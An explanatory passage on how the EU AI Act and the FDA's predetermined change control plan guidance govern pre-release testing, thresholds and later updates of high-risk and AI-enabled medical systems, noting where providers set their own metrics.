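Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before they go on the market or into service. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A shop's support agent would probably not count.

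An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The Act leaves the metrics, the thresholds and the number of trials to the provider. It defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation", but it doesn't prescribe how to keep the data independent, how often a provider may reuse them or how to check for leaks. A provider could decide in advance on a 60% threshold and a single test of 50 cases, though it would have to justify both as appropriate. For many high-risk uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to see the threshold before release. The Act requires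 technical documentation with test logs and signed, dated test reports, which the authorities can check later. Providers must also monitor their systems after release.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial change. If the system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial, so the original pass also covers later versions that differ only in those ways.

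The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned updates to AI-enabled medical devices in advance. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, explains how. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The section on development and testing covers data, retraining, acceptance criteria and how updates reach users. The manufacturer can release an update without a new submission if it falls within the authorised plan and meets the plan's criteria, but an update outside the plan may need one.

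The manufacturer still chooses the metrics and limits, but the FDA reviews them before the first update, when there is no failing candidate that looser limits could let through. The guidance also recommends assessing the combined effect of all the planned changes, which is relevant to the slow decline that Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated. It is a set of recommendations and doesn't specify a general pass mark or sample size. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether each update has passed.
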